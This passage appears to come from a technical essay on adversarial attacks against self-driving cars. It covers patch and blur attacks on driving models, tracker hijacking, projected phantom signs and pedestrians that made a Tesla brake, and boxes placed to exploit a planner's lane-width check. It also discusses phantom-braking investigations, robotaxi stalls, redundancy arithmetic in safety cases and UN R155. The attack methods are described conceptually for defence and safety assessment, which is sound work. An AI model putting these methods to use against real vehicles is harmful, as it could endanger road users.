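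The effect of a misread sign depends on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with later ones. If later readings replace earlier ones, an attacker who wants to change the speed limit the car reads has to fool it in the last stretch before the sign. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at long range.

Sign memory changes the priorities for defence, because a defence needs to restore only one clear view to stop a hiding attack but must work throughout the approach to stop a creation attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, for creation attacks.

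A self-driving car can safely remember a sign for a minute because the sign stays where it is. The same design wouldn't work for stopped vehicles, because the car would brake for ones that had already driven away. The low success rates of attacks that hide signs therefore don't carry over to attacks that hide vehicles or pedestrians.

### Models that steer the car directly

An end-to-end driving model maps sensor data directly to control commands or a planned path, so there may be no separate tracker to filter out a brief error. Other parts of the software can still override the model. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, using three publicly available driving systems, NEAT, TCP and Rails. They ran each system unmodified in the CARLA simulator, with a fixed patch in the scene meant to either stop the car or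 steer it out of its lane. Their attack used knowledge of the image model's internals but not of the rest of the system.

Patches that stopped the car often worked across the different systems, but changing its steering was harder. NEAT and TCP predict a series of points for the car to follow, and a conventional controller turns these into steering and throttle commands, which can weaken the effect of an attack. Both systems also compare the predicted direction with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the car steers towards the GPS point instead. This check protects against steering attacks but not against needless stops, because stopping doesn't conflict with the route.

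*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes JackZebra, an attack that can respond when the car does something unexpected, which a fixed patch can't do. The attacker drives in front of the victim, estimates its position and keeps changing a patch displayed on the attacking vehicle to steer the victim along a different route. In CARLA, this led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination in 34 of 39 pairs of routes. The researchers also tried it on a DonkeyCar, a small model car. The closed loop usually helps the defender because the car can correct its own errors, but here the attacker also used feedback.

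Fusion models can fail in closed-loop tests even when the attack affects only their cameras. *AD²* tested two of them, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1.13 km route through dense traffic in CARLA. Both models also use lidar, which the researchers did not attack. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause in camera images. It blurred every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame of video running at 20 frames a second.

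The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

| Model | Blurred frames | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100% | 100 |
| Transfuser | Every 11th | 100% | 36 |
| Transfuser | Every 4th | 100% | 18 |
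| Transfuser | All | 65% | 0.1 |
| Interfuser | None | 74% | 74 |
| Interfuser | Every 11th | 100% | 70 |
| Interfuser | Every 4th | 75% | 26 |
| Interfuser | All | 9% | 1.5 |

Two collisions with vehicles would give Transfuser's score of 36. If blurring fewer than two frames a second caused them, the model did little to discount single bad frames. With every frame blurred, its penalties equaled those for about a dozen such collisions. Interfuser did better under occasional blur, which the researchers attribute to a safety controller that restricts what the model may do. That controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time on the route even without an attack.

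The other two attacks gave much less regular results. Electromagnetic interference, which added coloured stripes to the images, left the driving score at a perfect 100 in 5 of 18 settings. Three of those were drives by Interfuser, which hadn't finished the route when it wasn't under attack. For Transfuser, a digital attack that added false objects did more damage when it altered every fourth frame (a score of 1.1) than when it altered every frame (23.4). With one route and apparently one drive per setting, the effect of an attack is hard to separate from chance differences in the traffic. The near-total failures under constant blur are probably real, but the smaller differences are unreliable.

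A low score doesn't always mean a crash, either. Under the strongest constant interference, Transfuser scored 0.3 with no recorded offence, because it got stuck about 3 m into the route.

The paper's attack detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. But it was trained on the same three types of attack it was tested on, and none of the attacks was designed to evade it. The paper leaves open how the car should respond to an alarm, though it suggests switching to a backup controller that stops the car safely.

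In lane keeping, too, a perception error may directly affect the controls. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Sato and colleagues showed that patterned patches on the road surface could make an automated lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver had time to react.

### What real attacks would show

Researchers staged all of the attacks described here, so the results show what is possible under their conditions, not how often anyone tries it. A confirmed malicious attack on a public road would show that someone had a motive and could get a pattern or a signal in front of a car. Investigators might also learn from the car's logs whether its tracker, its other sensors or its planner had limited the damage.

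An absence of reported cases would be harder to interpret. If an attack fails, nobody has a reason to look for a pattern. If it succeeds, the log records a missed sign or a false object, which looks like an ordinary detector error unless someone also inspects the scene. Suppose that attackers made 100 attempts, 5% of them changed how a car drove, and investigators recognized one in ten of those as deliberate. The expected number of confirmed cases would be 0.5, so an empty record would be unsurprising. The record would also be empty if nobody had tried, perhaps because there are easier ways to cause a crash. An operator therefore needs some estimate of how many attacks its cars have encountered before it can treat a clean record as evidence that they resist attacks.

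## A false emergency stop compared with a crash

An attack that causes a false emergency stop and one that causes a crash can both count as system-level successes, but they require different errors. To cause a crash by hiding a stopped car, an attacker usually has to keep it hidden until the self-driving car is too close to stop in time, which is about 20 m at 35 mph. To cause a false emergency stop, the attacker only has to make the software treat a false object as real long enough to trigger braking, and can choose when and where to do it.

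The usual tools also differ. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 studies and found that researchers mostly used specially designed physical objects to hide things, but used false signals for a much wider range of purposes, including creating and shifting objects.

### Redundancy has to be divided between the two

Suppose a car brakes when at least $k$ of its $n$ sensors detect an obstacle. An attacker must make $k$ sensors detect a nonexistent obstacle to cause a false stop, and must make $n-k+1$ sensors miss a real one to prevent braking, since that leaves only $k-1$ detecting it.

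| Rule for braking | Sensors to defeat when hiding an object | Sensors to deceive when creating one |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two | 1 | 2 |
| Any of three | 3 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

The two numbers always add up to $n+1$. A further sensor therefore gives the designer one more unit of protection, to spend on either hiding or creation. With only two sensors, one of the attacks always has to beat just one sensor. A third allows a majority rule under which both attacks have to beat two. (These are counts of sensors, not of devices the attacker needs. The cardboard boards with foil defeated three sensors at once, and Khan and Hasan's false pedestrians were meant to deceive two.)

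The same tradeoff applies to ordinary errors. Suppose each of two sensors independently misses a real obstacle 1% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 1% of the time. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will miss 0.01% of obstacles but brake falsely about 2% of the time. If it brakes only when both sensors report one, it will miss about 2% of obstacles but brake falsely 0.01% of the time.

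Engineers have a good reason to prefer the false stops. If a collision costs $C_c$, a needless stop costs $C_s$, and the software thinks there is a probability $p$ that the obstacle is real, then braking has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_c}$$

If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever $p$ exceeds about 1%. In the earlier example of the pedestrian who might be in the road, a camera report alone raised the odds to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. At 9%, the pedestrian is probably not there, but the car should still brake. A creation attack can therefore cause a false stop by raising $p$ above the braking threshold, even if the software still rates the object as unlikely to be real. The more heavily the software weighs collisions against needless stops, the lower that threshold is.

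How long a tracker keeps undetected objects involves a similar tradeoff. At 30 frames a second, a tracker with a reserved age of R = 60 keeps a real stopped car through almost two seconds of missed detections. But if an attacker gets a false object past the hit count, the tracker also keeps that object for two seconds after the attack ends. At 30 m/s (67 mph), the self-driving car travels 60 m in that time. With Apollo's R = 6, the tracker would delete either object after 0.2 seconds without a detection.

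Letting R depend on how long the tracker has followed an object could soften this. A car detected for five seconds could then keep its track longer than something that appeared a fifth of a second ago. This should help against invented objects, but not against an attack that takes over a well-established track. Sign memory favours attacks that create objects much more strongly, because the car keeps the sign until it has driven past.

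### What a hijacked track does to the car

Tracker hijacking, which drags an object's track away from the real object, can in principle cause either a false emergency stop or a crash. Jia and colleagues estimate that, with R = 60 and H = 6, a false cut-in can last two seconds, while the tracker loses a real car ahead for only 0.2 seconds.

Two seconds of braking at 8 m/s² would slow a car from 30 m/s to 14 m/s, and would stop a car travelling at 35 mph. This is dangerous in front of other traffic. The 0.2-second delay matters much less. The self-driving car covers 6 m in that time at 30 m/s, but the car ahead is moving as well, so the gap hardly changes. The self-driving car loses the full 6 m only if the car ahead has stopped or starts braking hard at the wrong moment. With no distance to spare, it would then hit the car ahead at about 10 m/s.

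So the evidence supports the false stop better than the crash. But two seconds is an upper limit, because the false track keeps moving sideways. In the worked example of hijacking, it reached 5.4 m/s after three frames. At that speed, a 1.8 m wide track would completely cross a 3.5 m wide lane in about one second. With Apollo's R = 6, the track would last only 0.2 seconds, and hard braking would slow the car by at most 1.6 m/s in that time.

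A crash becomes more plausible if the pattern keeps working after the hijacking. Jia and colleagues' method needs a false box only in the first attacked frame, and after that it can just erase the real one. Once the old track has drifted away, the attacker again has the easier task of preventing a new track, which a pattern can do for a long time without succeeding in every frame. Jia and colleagues didn't test this combination on a car that could brake, so it remains a possibility, but I would worry about it more than about the 0.2 seconds.

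### Whether stopping is safe

People often treat a stop as the safe outcome. It usually is safer than driving into something, but that depends on who is behind.

Take two cars travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, both able to brake at 8 m/s². The front car brakes hard for a hazard that doesn't exist, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. During those 1.5 seconds the front car loses 12 m/s and the gap shrinks by

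$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times 1.5^2 = 9 \text{ m}$$

which leaves 21 m. From then on both cars slow at the same rate, so the rear car keeps closing at 12 m/s. It covers the remaining 21 m in another 1.75 seconds, and the cars touch 3.25 seconds after the front car began to brake, at a closing speed of 12 m/s (27 mph).

If the front car had instead failed to detect a stationary object and hadn't braked, it would have hit the object at 30 m/s. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so that collision would involve about six times as much energy for the same masses.

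With equal braking, the two cars need the same distance to stop, so the gap between them only has to cover the distance the rear car travels while its driver reacts. That distance is the speed multiplied by the reaction time, so the cars avoid contact if the time gap between them is at least as long as the reaction time. Here the gap is one second and the reaction takes 1.5 seconds, so the driver needed a gap of 45 m but had only 30 m.

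| What happens at 30 m/s | Closing speed on contact |
|---|---|
| Front car brakes at 8 m/s², car 30 m behind brakes at 8 m/s² | 12 m/s |
| Front car brakes at 8 m/s², lorry 30 m behind brakes at 5 m/s² | 16 m/s |
| Front car brakes at 8 m/s², car 45 m behind brakes at 8 m/s² | No contact |
| Front car brakes at 3 m/s², car 30 m behind brakes at 8 m/s² | No contact |
| Car hits a stationary object without braking | 30 m/s |

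The lorry would need a gap of about 79 m, or 2.6 seconds, to avoid the collision. But a false stop at only 3 m/s² leaves at least about 25 m between the cars, because the driver behind can brake much harder. The severity of a false stop therefore depends on how hard the car brakes.

The calculation also leaves out what happens after the car stops. A car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle, and the next driver may not notice it in time. A brief false brake is therefore a different hazard from a permanent stop, although a test that counts "needless stops" might not distinguish them. Both are much less dangerous at 20 mph on a city street.

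### Phantoms on a billboard

The clearest demonstration of a creation attack on production cars is *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a study of advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues. They used ordinary pictures that contained no adversarial pattern. When they projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X, the car's Autopilot braked, slowing it from 18 mph to 14 mph.

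The researchers also added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital screen beside the road. The sign was visible for an eighth of a second, or about four frames at 30 frames a second, and Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. A person might well miss a sign shown that briefly. Mobileye's 630, a driver-assistance device, also gave false notifications when they showed it similar images.

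This attack requires no knowledge of the model, because the detector is correctly recognizing a picture of a stop sign. The researchers estimate that the equipment costs a few hundred dollars, and an attacker using a hacked billboard or a drone carrying a projector doesn't have to go near the scene. The picture also disappears afterwards, so unlike a sticker on a sign, it leaves no evidence on the road for investigators to find.

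The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither could have detected a pedestrian where there was only light on the road. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla had probably adopted a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car acts on a camera detection that the other sensors don't confirm. They inferred this from the car's behaviour and had no access to its software. One would expect such a policy, though, if a crash is worse than a false emergency stop. Under it, a second sensor does little to protect against attacks that make the car detect a nonexistent object, because either sensor's detection is enough to make the car act.

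The researchers proposed a defence called GhostBusters that uses only the camera. Four small networks examine an object's reflected light, context, surface and depth, and another model combines their outputs. On the researchers' own data, it achieved an impressive true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. But any filter that discards false objects also gives an attacker a way to get real ones discarded. The lidar check CARLO had the same weakness. To exploit it in GhostBusters, an attacker would have to make a real pedestrian look like a projection. A driving system could limit the damage by letting the filter cancel hard braking but never remove the object, so that the car still slows down and steers around it.

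These tests were run at low speeds on closed roads, using Tesla hardware from before the company moved to cameras alone. They show that false objects appearing briefly could make a production car brake, but not how today's software would respond.

### Stopping a car without deceiving any sensor

An attacker who only wants a self-driving car to stop may not need to cause a perception error. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations where a planner fails to proceed even though the perception system has described the scene correctly. The attacker could add only ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or another car, and could not simply block the car's path.

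A search like this needs a way to distinguish excessive caution from reasonable caution. Wan and colleagues wrote rules, which they call planning invariants, that describe where objects can be without giving the car a good reason to change its plan. For example, boxes that are entirely off the road shouldn't stop a car from following its lane. Their tool, PlanFuzz, generates many arrangements of objects that obey these rules and runs the planner on each. It measures how close the planner's code came to the wrong decision, then varies the arrangements that came closest. PlanFuzz needs this measurement because the planner's output is usually just "go" or "stop", which doesn't show whether one arrangement came closer than another.

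PlanFuzz tested three planners from two open-source systems, Apollo and Autoware, in eight kinds of driving scenario and found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in some other way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulated case studies, off-road boxes or parked bicycles left the car waiting indefinitely on an empty road or in front of an empty junction. In another case study, a car following behind made the self-driving car give up a lane change it needed.

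One of the Apollo flaws is in how the planner checks whether the lane has room for the car. The planner starts with the edges of the lane and moves each edge inwards if a stationary object is nearby, to leave 0.4 m between the car and the object. If the remaining width is less than the car's width of 2.11 m, the planner treats the lane as blocked.

Now put a box just outside each edge of a lane 2.8 m wide. Neither box is in the lane, and a car in the middle would have about 0.35 m to spare on each side before even reaching the edge. But the planner takes off 0.4 m on each side:

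$$2.8 - 2 \times 0.4 = 2.0 \text{ m}$$

This is less than 2.11 m, so the car stops. In a lane wider than 2.91 m, the same boxes would have no effect. A human driver would probably accept less than 0.4 m and drive through slowly, but the planner treats 0.4 m as a fixed requirement.

More sensors or frames would not have helped here, because the cameras, lidar and radar would all correctly detect two boxes by the road. Redundancy in perception can't prevent an attack like this, which targets the planner, a later part of the system. However, these were programmed planners from open-source projects, and engineers can fix this kind of fault once they know about it. PlanFuzz also requires access to the planner's code, which a developer has but an outside attacker usually doesn't.

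### Phantom braking without an attacker

Cars also brake for no reason when nobody is attacking them, and these cases are the best evidence of what false braking does in real traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has investigated several.

The largest investigation by number of reports covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records that the agency opened it in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. Drivers typically reported that a car on cruise control or Autopilot lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. There were about 25,900 reported incidents and no crashes.

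NHTSA has also investigated automatic emergency braking in Honda cars. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) opened the main case with 278 complaints about the Accord and CR-V, six of which alleged a crash. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in April 2024, when it covered almost 3 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. Across all sources, NHTSA listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system's limits, while many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the fault or had called it normal.

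A separate case began in January 2025. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

| Vehicles | Reports | Alleging a crash | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 1,182 complaints to NHTSA | 0 | Closed, June 2026 |
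| Honda Accord and CR-V | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 31 | Upgraded, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 reports from all sources | 3 | Pending, December 2025 |

The first two rows are roughly comparable, since both count complaints that owners sent to the regulator. If Tesla complaints had alleged crashes as often as the Honda ones, about 28 of them would have done so. One likely reason for the difference is how hard the cars braked. Losing 15 mph over two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², which a driver one second behind can cope with, as in the calculation for gentle braking. Emergency braking systems are designed to brake much harder. NHTSA noted that the Tesla slowdowns didn't shorten the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision, and that the slowdowns were separate from the car's automatic emergency braking.

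Drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, and the cars never came to a complete stop. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so we can learn little from the Tesla record about a driverless car that brakes to a halt and stays there. NHTSA also wrote that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

Some of the data in the file fitted the timing of Tesla's change in mid-2021 from fusing radar with cameras to using cameras alone. This would make sense if the radar had previously been able to veto a false camera detection. But complaints also rose with press coverage and with the opening of the investigation, so the timing alone can't show whether removing the radar caused more false braking. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, after Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. This suggests that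 false braking can be reduced in a camera-only car.

Regulators have begun to test for false braking. The 2024 US standard for automatic emergency braking includes two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadwork trenches, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. In both, the system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking, or about 2.5 m/s². That limit fits the rear-end calculation, because a driver one second behind could easily respond to a slowdown of that size. But the tests cover only two harmless scenes that are known to trigger false braking. A car could pass both and still brake hard for a projected image of a pedestrian. The tests also don't cover unwanted braking by cruise control, the subject of the Tesla complaints.

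### Robotaxis stuck in the road

For a driverless service, the main harm from a false stop may be the delay before the car moves again. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck beside traffic cones that weren't blocking its road. The car twice requested help from its remote operators, which made things worse, and a roadside team eventually had to drive out to it. The passenger lost more than ten minutes, and other drivers had to use the opposite lane to get past. The car's screen showed the surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect that the planner caused the problem, though Waymo hadn't published a cause.

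Many cars can also stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions around the city. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this, and so many asked at once that replies were delayed. Nothing had fooled the sensors, and the cautious response was reasonable for each car, but it failed because the whole fleet made it at the same time.

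Suppose 20 staff each take two minutes to answer a request, so that together they can answer ten a minute. If cars send eight requests a minute, the delays are short. If they send 15, the queue of cars standing in the street grows by five a minute for as long as the cause persists.

Stopped robotaxis have also obstructed emergency services. By the summer of 2023, San Francisco's fire department had complained of dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in its crews' way, for instance by stopping in front of fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. A car that blocks an ambulance can cause serious harm without a collision, so a count of collisions alone would leave that harm out.

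All of these cases were accidental, so they show what false or excessive stops can do, but not that anyone has used an adversarial example to cause one. People have, however, deliberately stopped robotaxis by cruder means. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco went out at night and disabled Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. This shows that some people are motivated to stop robotaxis, and it supports the old objection that an attacker with a simple method doesn't need a sophisticated one.

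Wan and colleagues compare repeated stops to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a website unavailable without breaking into it. They suggest that the attacker might be a rival company trying to damage an operator's reputation, or someone with political or financial motives. The main difference between an attack and an accident with the same cause is that an attacker can create the conditions for a stop where it does the most harm, such as at a motorway exit or outside a fire station.

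Such an attack also scales better than one on a single car. If 30 robotaxis from one fleet pass a spot each hour and each is stuck there for ten minutes, five will be stuck at any time on average. Two cardboard boxes could do this if the planner had a flaw they could trigger, and they would keep doing it until somebody removed them or the operator rerouted its cars. However, operators can see when several cars have stopped in the same spot, and a fleet that shares this information quickly could limit the damage to the first one or two cars.

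### When the alarm stops the car

Many proposed defences end by raising an alarm, but stopping the car in response may not be safe. If every alarm stops the car, anyone who can trigger the alarm can stop the car. An attacker might then succeed with a crude false object that the defence is sure to notice, instead of a convincing one, and a better attack detector would make this easier.

A car that stops after an alarm also has to rely on the perception that the alarm has called into question. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Its software had misinterpreted the collision and carried out a response that would normally have been sensible. No attack was involved, but a car responding to a suspected attack would also have to choose a manoeuvre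 without reliable information about its surroundings.

A graded response seems more promising than an automatic stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s when its camera shows an object 150 m ahead and its lidar doesn't. The car can stop in about 56 m by braking at 8 m/s², so it doesn't have to decide yet. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds, gently enough that the driver behind barely has to react, it travels 56 m and slows to 26 m/s, which reduces its stopping distance to 42 m. It is still 94 m from the object and has 60 more camera frames and perhaps 20 more lidar scans to help resolve the disagreement.

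This would protect against a false sign or pedestrian that appears for an eighth of a second at long range. It helps much less if the false object appears 60 m ahead, where the car has almost no distance to spare, and an attacker who understands the system would put it there. The software could check whether a pedestrian could have reached the middle of a road that was clear a tenth of a second earlier, but it can't dismiss every sudden appearance, because real pedestrians step out from behind parked vans. At that range it has to risk either a needless stop or a collision, and it should brake as long as a collision is far worse.

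The remaining protection is to make a false stop less dangerous. A car that keeps checking for the object while it brakes can release the brakes as soon as the object disappears, as the Tesla drivers did by pressing the accelerator. Braking at 8 m/s² for half a second slows the car by 4 m/s and brings it only 1 m closer to the car behind. If the driver behind takes another second to respond, the gap shrinks by 4 m more. With a 30 m gap this is alarming but harmless, whereas a full stop for the same false object would have caused a 12 m/s collision.

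## What redundancy can support in a safety argument

Before putting driverless cars on the road, a company has to convince regulators, and itself, that they are safe enough. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with requiring every vehicle to meet a single performance figure.

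A safety case usually divides a broad claim into narrower ones that tests can support. The broad claim might be that the car almost never hits a stopped vehicle. To support it through redundancy, the company claims that its camera channel rarely misses a stopped vehicle, that its radar and lidar channel rarely misses one either, and that the two channels almost never miss the same one. Ordinary driving can show fairly easily how often each channel errs. The argument depends heavily on how often they err together, which is much harder to show.

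### The cost of a shared cause

In the Mobileye example, each channel makes dangerous errors at a rate of $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ per hour. If the channels are independent, they err together at $\lambda^2 = 10^{-8}$, or once in 100 million hours.

Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each channel's errors has a cause that defeats the other channel too, such as heavy spray or a mistake in training data that both channels use. The joint rate becomes

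$$\lambda_{\text{both}} \approx \beta\lambda + \big[(1-\beta)\lambda\big]^2$$

With $\beta$ = 1%, the shared cause produces $10^{-6}$ joint failures per hour, and coincidence adds about $10^{-8}$. Joint failures are therefore about 100 times as frequent as they would be from coincidence alone.

| Share of errors with a shared cause | Both channels err about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
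| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

Shared causes of error limit the benefit of improving each channel. If each channel became ten times as reliable, the joint rate would fall only about tenfold with $\beta$ still at 1%, compared with a hundredfold if errors were independent. Adding a third channel would hardly help if the same cause also defeated it.

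Counting by the hour understates the problem, because most perception errors are brief. If each error lasts one second, two independent errors overlap only about once in 180 billion hours, while the shared cause still makes both channels fail once in a million hours.

The company therefore has to show that $\beta$ is tiny, which takes a lot of driving. As a rule of thumb, $T$ hours without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the failure rate is below $3/T$. Showing that a channel makes fewer than one error in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 error-free hours, while directly showing fewer than one joint failure in 100 million hours takes 300 million hours without one. Counting shared errors takes just as much driving. To show that fewer than 0.01% of a channel's errors are shared, the company would have to examine about 30,000 errors and find none that are shared, which takes 300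 million hours at one error per 10,000 hours.

So the reduction in test driving that Mobileye describes comes from assuming independence. Engineers can give good reasons for this assumption, such as different sensor physics, separate training data and separate computers, but it is hard to see how such reasons could establish a figure as small as 0.01%.

### When someone chooses the conditions

Heavy spray occurs with some frequency, and a large enough fleet will eventually measure how often it causes trouble. If condition $x$ occurs with probability $p(x)$ and makes the car fail with probability $f(x)$, the failure rate in ordinary driving is an average:

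$$\sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$$

An attacker chooses $x$, so the chance that the attack succeeds is close to the largest $f(x)$ among the conditions the attacker can create, however rarely those conditions occur by themselves. For example, random dents in Cao and colleagues' traffic cone rarely fooled both detectors, but the calculated dents always did. No car will meet the calculated shape by accident, so a fleet could drive for a billion hours without encountering this failure.

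Attacks add $a \times s$ to the failure rate, where $a$ is how often a car meets an attempted attack and $s$ is the chance that the attempt works. If a car meets an attempt once in 10 million hours and half of them work, attacks cause a failure once in 20 million hours, which is five times the rate at which the two independent channels would fail together by accident.

Redundancy can lower $s$, but $a$ depends on what people decide to do. It may stay close to zero for years and then rise within a week because someone publishes a pattern that anyone can print. A company can't estimate $a$ from its driving logs. It can more credibly argue about $s$ alone, by stating what happens if someone with specified means attempts an attack.

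### Evidence that could support a claim about attacks

A testable safety claim might be that a person with $1,000, ordinary workshop tools and access to the roadside, but not to the car's software, can't make a car traveling at up to 35 mph hit a stopped vehicle. This is narrower than "nobody can fool our sensors", which is too broad to test. A regulator can check each part of the narrower claim, or object that $1,000 is too low.

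The published attacks vary widely in cost and in the access they require, from a few hundred dollars' worth of projection equipment to a laser that has to track the lidar on a moving car. Keeping the system's design secret makes most attacks on robotaxis harder, but software can leak and employees change jobs. The company's own testers should therefore have full access to the networks, the fusion rule, the tracker settings and any attack detector, and enough time to design attacks around them. If the testers' attacks still fail, those by outsiders with less knowledge will probably fail too.

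The published research can't replace these tests. Khan and colleagues found that few of the 48 studies they reviewed examined sensor fusion, and that most tested their attacks on recorded data or in simulation. Sixteen of the studies proposed defences aimed at several sensors or their fusion, but often without testing whether fusion would stop the attack, so a company can't use those untested proposals as evidence that it would.

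The number of test drives also matters. If an attack causes no collision in ten drives, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Reducing that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 drives without a collision, and the limit applies only to the attack tested.

The results should give the speed of the car and the distance at which it detects the object under attack, because the company can convert that distance into a safe speed. If the car detects an obstacle reliably from a distance $d$, reacts after a time $t$ and brakes at a rate $a$, the highest speed from which it can stop is

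$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

In the simulated stop-sign tests, the detector YOLOv5 reliably found the SysAdv sign, which was designed with braking distances in mind, only within 15 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop in that distance from up to 24 mph, or from 30 mph with no delay. This fits the simulation, where the car stopped every time at 25 mph but usually ran the sign at 30 mph. A company with results like these could limit its cars to 24 mph wherever they depend on the camera to find a sign, which would be a more useful conclusion than an average success rate.

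The safety case also has to cover what the car does when its sensors disagree. A car that stops whenever this happens passes some of the risk to the drivers behind it, so the company needs separate limits on how often its cars stop needlessly, how hard they brake and where they stop.

### Whether the money belongs elsewhere

An attacker who can forge commands to a car's brakes and steering doesn't need to fool any sensor, so extra cameras or lidars would offer little protection. A security engineer might therefore still spend the budget on something else. Most cars carry these commands over an internal network called the Controller Area Network. According to *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), this network doesn't authenticate its messages, and experiments have shown that attackers can reach vehicle networks remotely, for instance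 through telematics or infotainment systems.

A remote attack can also affect many cars at once. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone compromises 2,000 cars, the expected number of affected cars is 20 a year, the same as from 20 roadside attacks a year that each affect one car. At the other extreme, anyone can disable a single robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

This is a strong argument about priorities, and most companies should probably put software security first. But some work on perception also reduces accidental errors. For example, the change that stops repeated patterns from confusing stereo cameras also helps with ordinary fences. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* also argues for assessing attackers by how easily defenders could detect them and how much physical harm they could do, as well as by their resources and knowledge. A sticker that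 stays up unnoticed for weeks and can cause a collision would then rank as a greater threat than the difficulty of the attack alone suggests.

Giving an attack low priority also doesn't show that the car resists it. In a safety case, a developer can openly accept the risk of roadside attacks, give the reasons and name the events that would prompt a review. The developer shouldn't list sensor fusion as the protection if nobody has tested whether it stops these attacks.

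### What the cybersecurity rules cover

The main binding text is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the security vendor VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. Manufacturers need a certified system for managing cybersecurity and an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures, concentrating on the risks rated high in the assessment. A threat that the manufacturer rates as low may therefore receive little testing.

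An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. Two of them concern sensors, but the protective measures beside them suit a different kind of attack:

| Threat in the annex | Measure beside it | Fit with the attacks in this field |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Could include a laser aimed at a lidar, but the attacker doesn't use remote access |
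| Manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, with a magnet near a gearbox sensor as the example | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorized access | Could include a printed patch, but the attacker never touches the car |

The annex comes closest to sensor fusion in an entry about tampering with a vehicle's monitoring systems, which suggests that comparing data from different sources could reduce attacks on sensor data. It doesn't specify how to compare the data or what the vehicle should do when the sources conflict. An amendment took effect in January 2024, and GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes it as clarifying the examples of spoofing. The current examples cover forged messages, such as those from satellites or other vehicles, but not false laser echoes.

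Regulation 155 doesn't mention machine learning or adversarial inputs, but it requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk" and to find another suitable measure if the listed one isn't sufficient. An authority could use these clauses to ask about adversarial patches, but a manufacturer that left patches out could argue that it had covered everything on the list. The regulation also requires vehicles to provide data for analysing attempted attacks. This data could help investigators distinguish an attack from an ordinary detector error if the car keeps the raw sensor data and not just the list of detected objects.

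### Where the technical standards divide the problem

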